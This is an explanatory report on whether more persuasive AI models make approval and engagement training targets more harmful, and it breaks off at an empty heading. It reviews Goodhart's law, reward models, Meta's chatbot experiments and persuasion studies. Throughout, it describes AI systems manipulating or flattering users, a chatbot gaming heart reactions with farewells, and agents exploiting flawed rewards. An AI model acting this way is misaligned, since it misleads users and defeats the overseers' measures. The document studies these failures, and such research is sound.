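# Does growing AI persuasiveness make approval and engagement targets more dangerous?

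## Approval and engagement as training targets, and how persuasion is measured

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Meta AI runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how text continues. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so companies train the model further and keep adjusting it once people use it. Ideally they would adjust it towards what is good for the user, like a correct answer, a sound decision or a solved problem. Nobody can measure that across millions of conversations, so companies measure related things, such as whether the user clicked thumbs-up, which of two answers a rater preferred, how long the session lasted and whether the person came back the next day.

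A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Approval proxies come from people's judgements of answers, and engagement proxies come from use. The two tend to move together. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied new users of Meta's chatbot, who can attach a heart to any reply they like. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up clicks went with 5% higher odds.

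### Goodhart's law

A proxy can be informative until someone optimizes for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people play better on average, so the team will probably beat one picked at random. But the ten tallest candidates are rarely the ten best, and a coach who selects only for height will pass over good players.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Goodhart's law is now best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

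David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, and a basketball coach who selects players by height could run into all of them. Height and ability are different things, so selecting for height only partly selects for ability (regressional Goodhart). The link between them may also break down at unusual heights, for example if the very tallest candidates have bad knees (extremal). Thick-soled shoes raise a player's measured height without improving his game (causal). Candidates who learn the coach's rule can stand on tiptoe when measured (adversarial).

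The amount of damage depends on the gaps between the proxy and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, where it makes things worse. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps occur. If these gaps are rare enough, the highest-scoring options are still decent choices, but if they occur occasionally, a strong enough search for high scores will find them. For a chatbot, a large gap would be an answer that users love but that is bad for them.

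The optimization pressure on the proxy is how hard a company searches for high scores. The company applies it to a chatbot by training on ratings and by choosing between product versions.

### How ratings shape a model

After a model has learned to predict text, it goes through post-training, which shapes how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update for flattering users, describes the usual order. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of good answers written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

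Training a model on human approval takes far more scores than people could supply, so companies train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings.

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is assumed to be 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
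3. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the choices that raters actually made.
4. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, with no human in the loop.

The chatbot is thus trained to score well on a prediction of what raters like. The reward model that makes this prediction can pick up any quirk in the raters' taste, and it adds errors of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. Informative answers are often longer, so a reward model may treat length as a sign of quality, and training a chatbot on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

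Approval is only one of several training signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its own rules of behaviour alongside whether users like the answers, and the result depends on how these are weighted. Some ratings come from paid annotators who follow guidelines, and others from users who click as they please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that companies are drawn to users' clicks because they cost nothing, fit the commercial interest in satisfied customers who use the product more, and may help tailor answers to each person.

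Meta's heart reactions show the whole sequence, including where the proxy diverges from the goal. Users leave a heart on only about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, and added its score to the scores for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was zero in the first, 0.1 in the second (against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety) and 0.3 in the third. In tests with live users, the second version received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third received 28% more than the first.

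Most of the visible change was in tone, with replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. But the helpfulness score, which is also a proxy because it comes from another reward model, fell by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the larger one. The most heavily trained version also began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and when a user's message was unclear, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because farewells and hearts occur together at the end of good conversations, but an early farewell does not make a conversation good.

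### How companies choose between versions

Companies also run A/B tests of finished versions on the public. They randomly assign some users to a new version and others to the current one, then compare what the two groups do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. If the new version does well, it replaces the old one. Such a test can favour versions that influence users even if no training signal rewarded that influence, because a version that happens to hold people's attention is more likely to be kept.

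*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested new versions of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test ran for seven days, typically with 10% of the traffic going to each version, and the team judged the result by two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven would count as 0.43. Engagement depth is the total engagement per person, counting only people who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between the summer of 2024 and April 2025 beat the version before them, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

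Those gains do not necessarily mean that anything went wrong. Over the same project, the characters' rate of following instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and people may simply have used them more because they were better. It is impossible to tell from the engagement numbers whether that was the reason.

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. Nie and colleagues cannot train on engagement directly, because they can measure it only after people have used a version for a week. They train mainly on a reward model built from annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. With live users, breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had led version 12 to produce replies that the reward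 model could not score reliably, and now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

The A/B test revealed that the reward model no longer tracked engagement, but it could not have revealed whether engagement still tracked the user's good, because engagement was the measure of success. The pressure also builds over time, as conversations with each version are used to train the next. Usage directly affects the training data too, since the team selected examples using one model that predicts whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes and another that predicts a thumbs-up.

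### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Researchers define persuasion and related terms differently. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) use "persuasion" broadly for influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Within this category, they distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on open reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They define deception as manipulation through false beliefs. Below, "manipulation" means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and "sycophancy" means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

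Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to put all his savings into his cousin's restaurant, and asks what it thinks. It could reply that the plan is inspired and that family businesses have a special strength. This is sycophancy, and it leaves his opinion unchanged or strengthens it. The chatbot could instead point out that he would have nothing left if the restaurant closed, ask whether he has seen the accounts, and suggest a smaller stake. If he then changes his mind, he knows why and can check each reason. But if the chatbot invents a statistic about failed restaurants, or tells him that a man who loved his children would never consider the investment, it is manipulating him, even if keeping his savings is wiser.

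He might click thumbs-up after any of these replies, and the click would look the same in the training data.

The categories also overlap. Praise for the plan that rests on made-up figures is both sycophantic and deceptive, and Jones and Bergen note that a selective choice of true facts does not fit clearly under either reason or manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts on that incentive systematically, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Covertness helps distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because people usually know when someone is arguing with them. But it is hard to measure, because people may be wrong about what a system is doing, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour can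 prompt them to say yes.

### How researchers measure persuasion

The standard experiment measures how far a conversation changes people's opinions and doesn't capture most of these distinctions. The largest example is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which studied 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant received a random political issue and rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position. The chats could last two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards participants rated the same statements again. A control group did the ratings without any persuasive conversation.

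The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. The change from before to after among the people who chatted is not enough to measure it, because opinions also change for other reasons, such as people answering carelessly the first time or reconsidering after explaining themselves in writing. These changes occur in the control group too, and random assignment should make them about equal in both groups. Researchers use the first rating to adjust for where each person began, which gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people.

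Results are given in percentage points (pp). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which some of the persuaders were ordinary people recruited online. The control group had a neutral chat with a chatbot about something other than politics. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who talked with an ordinary persuader ended up 4.7 pp closer to full agreement, on average, than the control group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.3 to 6.1 pp, so the effect was clearly above zero. AI persuaders did better by a further 8.2 pp, which puts them about 13 pp above the control group.

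An effect of 5 pp is an average shift, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Everyone might have moved five points, or one person in ten might have moved fifty. Hackenburg and colleagues report the share of converts separately. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

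A persuasion score measures persuasive capability, meaning how far a model can shift beliefs or behaviour under stated conditions when set to do so. It does not measure how the model achieves the shift, so a change of opinion caused by a false claim counts as much as one caused by a true claim. In the British experiments of 2025, an automated check rated 19% of the models' claims as inaccurate.

### The question

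In everyday use, chatbots usually aren't instructed to persuade anyone, but training and product tests favour replies that people approve of or come back for. A model can win approval and repeat use by helping people or by influencing them. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system has little incentive to influence people if its output barely affects them, but often has one if it can influence them easily, because its reward usually depends on what they do. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial Goodhart, where the trained model itself manipulates the proxy, from its results on the grounds that the models involved were too weak for it. The paper warned that those results might not hold for stronger models.

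Suppose a company keeps using the same proxy, with thumbs-up clicks and return visits weighted in the same way, and only the model's persuasiveness increases. Do users form worse beliefs and make worse decisions than they would have with the less persuasive model, and does that harm keep growing as the model becomes more persuasive?

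## The argument that better persuasion makes a flawed target more harmful

According to the amplification argument, the answer to both parts of that question is yes. A company can leave its proxy exactly as it is and still get worse results for users, because a more persuasive model earns more of its approval and engagement through influence. The argument has four premises:

1. The proxy rises when the model helps the user, but it also rises when the model influences the user in ways that don't help.
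2. Optimization pushes the model towards whichever of the two raises the proxy more cheaply.
3. Persuasive capability makes influence cheaper.
4. Nothing else offsets this. Help does not become cheaper at the same rate, the company does not repair the proxy, and users do not become harder to influence.

"Cheaply" here means using less of whatever is scarce, such as room in an answer, the user's patience or changes to the model during training.

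*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a formula that illustrates the first three premises. It splits an answer's score, r, into two parts: r = αq + (1 − α)s. Here q is how acceptable the answer really is, s is a feature that raters reward even though it has no real connection with quality, and α, a number from 0 to 1, is how much of the score reflects quality.

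In an invented example, α is 0.8, so quality gets four fifths of the weight in the score. A frank answer with a quality of 0.9 and no flattery scores 0.72. A flattering answer with a quality of 0.7 scores 0.56 plus 0.2 times s, where s is how well the flattery works. If the model flatters clumsily and s is 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.66 and the frank answer wins. If the model flatters expertly and s is 1, the flattering answer scores 0.76 and wins despite its lower quality. The flattering answer wins whenever s is above 0.8, even though the proxy hasn't changed and still gives most of the weight to quality.

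### Where the incentive to influence comes from

Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps and collects a reward at each one. In their version, the reward also depends on the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change that state.

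The main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. After three steps, the ratings he gave at the time add up to 100 points more than if the system had done nothing. For a system that maximizes this sum and plans at least three steps ahead, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even though Bob at the start would have wanted never to see such material.

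Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. Suppose the system can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without doing so. Then, if the system plans over a long enough period, every optimal policy changes the person. This is because the system gives up reward only once to change the person but gains extra reward at every later step. If it gives up 100 points and then gains 5 extra points per step, it recovers the loss after 20 steps.

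The theorem takes the system's power to influence people as given. Greater persuasive capability would reduce the points lost in changing someone or increase the points gained afterwards. If a more persuasive model could change the same person at a loss of 50 points, it would need only 10 steps to recover them, and influence would produce a net gain in conversations that were previously too short for it.

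For chatbots trained on ratings, influence may take fewer than 10 steps. Raters compare answers after reading them, so the answers can affect the state of mind in which raters judge them. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can reward a model for persuading raters to choose its answer by any means that works, including flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving out inconvenient information.

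A longer planning period can also work against influence. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a system will always choose it when looking only one step ahead, but not when planning further. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer planning periods. Whether an engagement proxy rewards a harmful kind of influence therefore depends partly on whether the user's regret affects engagement within the period the company measures.

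It is hard to call the influence harmful when the person's own judgement of it changes. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for fast food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than nagging her about her diet, so it soothes her. She goes on eating badly and is content, though she would have been horrified by this at the start. They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement the system should serve, such as the person's first view, their last view, or the view they would have reached without the system. Every rule either leaves some incentive for influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing.

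Users' later ratings therefore can't establish the harm that the amplification argument claims. An outside standard is needed, such as the accuracy of a belief or the state of someone's health or savings. Such standards exist for many, but not all, of the questions people bring to a chatbot.

### Why persuasion might improve faster than help

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gives a reason to expect that the gap between influencing people and helping them will widen. A campaigner who wants to win someone's vote for a candidate can try many approaches and see which ones work, or build a good model of the voter's behavior and use it to find the right words. But trial and error can't show the campaigner how to help the voter work out whether that candidate would bring about the kind of society the voter wants, because the results don't come soon enough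 to learn from.

*What failure looks like* predicts that machine learning, as a powerful form of trial and error, will speed up progress on goals that are easy to measure over short periods, like persuading someone or making them feel less uncertain. Progress on the matching goals that are hard to measure, like helping someone find out what is true, will lag behind. On the fourth premise, Christiano expects people to notice when a proxy goes wrong and to repair it or ban the worst abuses, which will work for a while. He expects the systems to eventually become too complex for people to correct by thinking about them. The corrections will then also have to come from trial and error, which needs an easily measured target of its own.

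The essay is a forecast and offers no data. Its contrast also fits some kinds of help better than others. A company can check by trial and error whether a program runs or a sum is correct, and companies do reward correct answers in post-training. Advice about a marriage or a career is closer to Christiano's example, because the user can give a thumbs-up within seconds but may not know for years whether the advice was good.

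Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they depended on people's work and participation, and that this protection will weaken as AI replaces both. One of their six core claims is close to the amplification argument: where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively and make the outcomes worse. Their example is online content, which A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have already made more addictive. AI could search for psychological weaknesses more efficiently than those methods did, which would be dangerous even if the target were still human engagement.

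Kulveit and colleagues also don't expect people to adapt in time. Over a few decades, societies have slowly become more aware of spam, social media addiction and online radicalization. AI brings subtler versions of all of these, and if it also makes new ones appear faster, people have less time to learn to recognize each one. In the past, competition between cultures also limited the harm, because a culture that badly damaged its members tended to lose out to others and disappear.

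Their conclusion, that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, is much stronger than the amplification argument requires. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That objection matters less for the narrower argument about chatbots, which only concerns what happens if persuasiveness rises.

### A model of divided effort

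The extent to which influence replaces help depends on how well each raises the proxy relative to the other. A small model, original to this report, illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a chatbot has one unit of effort to spend on each user. It spends a share x on helping and the remaining 1 − x on influence. Its skill at helping is a and its skill at influence is k. The proxy is

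a√x + k√(1 − x).

The first term is the help the user receives and the second is the influence. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the first bit of effort on either activity achieves more than the last.

Optimization moves effort between the two until a little more of either would raise the proxy by the same amount. That happens when a/√x = k/√(1 − x), so the share spent on influence, 1 − x, is k²/(a² + k²).

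| Skill at helping (a) | Skill at influence (k) | Effort spent on influence | Help delivered | Influence delivered | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

Only the skill at influence changes in the first three rows. As it rises from 0.5 to 2, the help delivered falls by half while the proxy doubles. A company that watched only the proxy would see each new version as an improvement.

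In the last row, both skills are double what they were in the second row. Their ratio is the same, so half of the effort still goes into influence, but the user gets twice as much help. If newer models improve at both skills at the same rate, each new model leaves users better off, as long as the only harm from influence is the effort it takes away from helping.

So for the harm to grow from one generation of models to the next, persuasion has to improve faster than helpfulness, or influence has to do harm of its own. Improving slightly faster may not be enough. If skill at helping doubles and skill at influence quadruples from their values in the second row, the share of effort spent on influence rises from 50% to 80%, as the argument predicts, but the help delivered also rises, from 0.71 to 0.89. With the same doubling in skill at helping, skill at influence would have to grow more than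 fivefold before the user received less help than at the start. Users would still get less help than from an equally skilled chatbot that did not try to influence them, but they might never notice, since each model would help them more than the last.

The second condition changes the result much more. Suppose that each unit of influence does twice as much harm as a unit of help does good, because it leaves people with false beliefs or leads them into bad decisions. The user in the second row is then 0.71 worse off than with no chatbot, and equal progress in both skills doubles that loss to 1.41 in the last row. If a unit of influence does only half as much harm as a unit of help does good, the same progress doubles the user's net benefit, from 0.35 to 0.71.

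The shift toward influence is more sudden when returns diminish less. With square roots, raising k from 0.9 to 1.1 while a stays at 1 moves the share spent on influence from 45% to 55%. If the square roots are replaced with powers of 0.9, so that returns hardly diminish, the same increase in k moves the share from 26% to 72%. With no diminishing returns, the chatbot spends everything on helping until k exceeds a, and then everything on influence.

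The model leaves out that help and influence are often the same activity. A chatbot that warns a man about putting all his savings into a restaurant helps him by persuading him, and it will do this better if it can explain clearly and anticipate his objections. Those abilities raise both a and k, while skill at inventing statistics raises only k. Which of the two conditions holds therefore depends partly on what kind of persuasion models are getting better at.

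### Do more capable systems exploit flawed rewards more?

The second premise, also built into the model, is that the chatbot finds the best split, which a real system may not do. In their earlier paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues stress that an incentive is only something that training would reward. A system may fail to act on it because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training has settled on another strategy that works well enough. More capable systems should overcome these obstacles more often, which would make a flawed reward more dangerous even if nobody were trying to make the system persuasive.

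Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using small neural networks in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained networks of different sizes on each, and scored the results by a separate "true" reward that described what a designer would want. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

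In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size because the larger networks had switched to a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the flawed reward was a high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept it stopped on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average journey time became much longer because some passengers never reached their destinations.

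The effect depended on the kind of flaw. Of the four proxy rewards that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, only one led to a fall in the true reward. Three of the four that measured something different from the goal, such as speed instead of journey time, led to a fall, as did the ninth, which measured the right thing in too small an area. Pan and colleagues tested only these nine proxies and chose the flaws themselves, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often real proxies fail. But approval and engagement are closer to the second kind, since they measure something different from the user's good.

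Training drove the true reward down even when the proxy was strongly correlated with it. In most of the simulations the two rewards rose and fell together, and they still did after the true reward had dropped, though less closely. Only one of the traffic cases had a negative correlation. By the same reasoning, a company cannot use the fact that users generally click thumbs-up on good answers to conclude that those clicks are a safe target.

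Pan and colleagues also tried making systems more capable in ways other than enlarging their networks. When the self-driving cars could control their acceleration more finely, the flawed reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that put too little weight on smooth flying improved the true reward at first and then reduced it.

Whether some of the falls count as failures is a matter of judgement. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks did better at what they were rewarded for, protecting the patient from dangerously low blood sugar. They also used more insulin, which Pan and colleagues counted as a failure because they had defined the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low by acting early. This counted as a failure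 because the public might not have accepted restrictions before it could see the need for them. In both simulations, the larger networks pursued the reward without cheating but neglected what it left out.

In another version of Riverraid, a flawed reward did no harm as networks improved. It rewarded surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game's score, which normally comes from shooting things. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they collected points by passing checkpoints. This resembles the last row of the table, where skill at the proxy also brings enough real benefit. However, some networks found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive forever without shooting.

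If abrupt changes like the one on the motorway occurred in chatbots, a good record with earlier models would give little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to build warning systems that compared each network's actions with those of a small network known to behave acceptably. Each system did little better than chance, or worse, at telling bad networks from good ones on at least one task.

### How far a proxy can be pushed

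Other results from 2022 give less reason to think that larger language models exploit a flawed reward more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied language models answering a wide range of prompts. Measuring what people really want would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, optimized a language model to score well on the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

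The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far optimization had moved the model from where it started. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their answers differ more. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in the gold score followed

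- R = d(α − βd) when the language model wrote n answers and the proxy picked the best one
- R = d(α − β log d) when it was trained by reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. With the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is gone when d reaches 5. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point, the optimized model is worse than the one the company started with.

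The researchers chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also predicted the results well when they raised the number to 60,000.

β falls as the proxy reward model gets larger, so a larger proxy can withstand more optimization. In the first formula, halving β with α fixed would double both the distance to the peak and its height. More ratings also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. The damage therefore depends on the amount of optimization relative to the quality of the proxy, which a company can improve.

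The finding most relevant to the amplification argument is that a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. A model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers from the start than one with 1.2 billion, and it gained less from optimization. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score was almost the same for both models, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers had expected the larger model to go wrong sooner. They suggest that a larger model may be better at imitating good human answers without putting more optimization pressure on the reward model.

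This contradicts Pan and colleagues less than it seems to. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared only two sizes, while Pan and colleagues found sudden changes within far wider ranges. More importantly, nobody in the experiment could be influenced. The gold model's judgement was correct by definition, so even a misleading answer counted as good if the gold model scored it highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge this limitation and note that human raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Persuasion would widen that gap between the ratings and the rater's real interests.

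Later work has extended the curve but has not closed the gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices between answers, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's verdicts were used in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so greater capability can make at least one crude way of exploiting a proxy less common. However, correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiments as the closest precedent for its own, and notes that they produced no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

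These results support part of the second premise. Optimization finds the flaws in a reward, and optimizing a fixed proxy harder eventually makes outcomes worse. The results don't establish that more capable language models exploit their rewards more, and none of the studies varied how persuasive a model was. Testing the rest of the premise requires training models on feedback from people they can influence, and measuring whether models' ability to persuade is improving faster than their ability to help.

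The 2022 curves also suggest a remedy that matters for the fourth premise. Companies can collect new ratings as the model changes and train a new reward model on them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calculates that covering the same total distance in m rounds, with a new reward model each time, raises the final gold score by βd log m, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. New ratings correct the reward model where it has drifted from what raters now think, but not where the chatbot has changed what they think. Carroll and colleagues make this point about retraining in general. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will rate conspiracy theories highly in every new round.

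## The argument that the danger levels off

Sceptics can accept that a flawed proxy rewards influence and still doubt that each more persuasive model will harm users more than the last. They argue that extra capability soon stops making models much more persuasive, and that getting people to listen is harder than persuading them. They also argue that people are difficult to fool and learn to distrust anyone with something to gain, and that companies notice when a proxy goes wrong and correct it.

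Much of this argument comes from writing about elections and advertising, so applying it to chatbots that people open for help takes some care.

### Diminishing returns to capability

A message that rambles or changes the subject persuades hardly anyone. A better model can fix this, but once its messages are coherent and on topic, the remaining obstacles lie mostly outside the model, in how good the available arguments are and how firmly people already hold their views. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reported "sharply diminishing returns" to model size for single political messages. Coherence and staying on topic appeared to account for the larger models' advantage.

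Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount of persuasion, so the law doesn't itself imply a ceiling. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the gain in later experiments with conversations at about 1.6 pp for every tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, a company needs 100 times the computing power to gain 3.2 pp and 1,000 times to gain 4.8 pp. That is expensive, but a company that multiplied its computing power by the same factor every year would gain the same amount every year. The case for a ceiling rests on the coherence explanation, because a message that is already fully coherent can't become much more so.

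In the effort-split model from the previous section, a is the chatbot's skill at helping and k is its skill at influence. If persuasion has a ceiling, k stops growing when it gets there. If a keeps rising, the chatbot moves effort back towards helping. With k fixed at 1, doubling a from 1 to 2 cuts the share of effort spent on influence from 50% to 20%, and the influence delivered falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

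However, a model can become more persuasive without becoming larger. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute expects that future gains may come more from post-training than from size. Companies also optimize for approval during post-training, so a limit on the gains from size would not rule out gains from the stage of training that matters most to the amplification argument.

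### The scarcity of attention

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, has argued in several pieces that the need to win attention limits AI's influence. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard part. In *Don't Panic Yet*, he and Sacha Altay describe attention as the main bottleneck for misinformation. A false story has no effect until someone sees it, and it has to compete with everything else that person could be reading or watching. Making such stories cheaper or better does little to increase demand for them.

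*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same reasoning to experiments, which it calls "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have signed up, they read long and detailed replies, and they trust the chatbot as a source by default. Campaigns have to interrupt people who are doing something else. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

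The advertising research often cited in support is more relevant to skill than to attention. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants were randomly assigned to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked about the candidates. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the targeted candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, the second of which was too small to distinguish from zero.

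Because the researchers assigned people to watch the advertisements, inattention can't easily explain these small effects. More tellingly, the effects varied little across the 49 professionally made advertisements, even though these included both attacks and promotions from different campaigns and outside groups. If professional craft makes so little difference, a chatbot's extra skill might not make much either.

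Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, and acknowledge that small effects could add up. Simon and Altay answer this with a study in which about 1.7 million voters were shown an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small effect on vote share in a field experiment whose advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times.

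An advertisement can't answer questions, though. The ads shifted opinions of the candidates by about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, while AI persuaders in the experiment described earlier moved people about 13 percentage points more than a neutral chat did. The two studies asked about different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that advertising is a poor guide to how persuasive a conversation can be.

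In the effort-split model, scarce attention means that k applies to only a few conversations. If influence can work in one conversation in ten and the chatbot tries it only there, the average influence across all conversations is a tenth of what it would otherwise be, but people in the conversations where it works are influenced just as strongly.

Defenders of the amplification argument can reply that an engagement target rewards a chatbot for creating the exposure that political persuaders lack. Users have already opened the app and asked for something. Training that favours longer sessions and more return visits may also increase the number of conversations in which the chatbot can influence them. Meta's tests of its AI characters show that a company can increase exposure by choosing between versions.

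The election concerns that Simon and Altay consider overblown include close relationships between people and AI. Tadepalli limits his claim to direct political and social media persuasion, and notes that an AI in control of a platform could also manipulate the platform's recommendations. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post about much more powerful systems, suggests that people may be unable to avoid AI.

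This reply works better for engagement than for approval, because a thumbs-up at the end of a short answer gives the chatbot no particular reason to prolong the conversation. An hour spent chatting about a television series does not necessarily give a chatbot any influence over someone's savings, but it does remove the campaign's main obstacle, which was getting people to respond at all.

### Vigilance and persuasion knowledge

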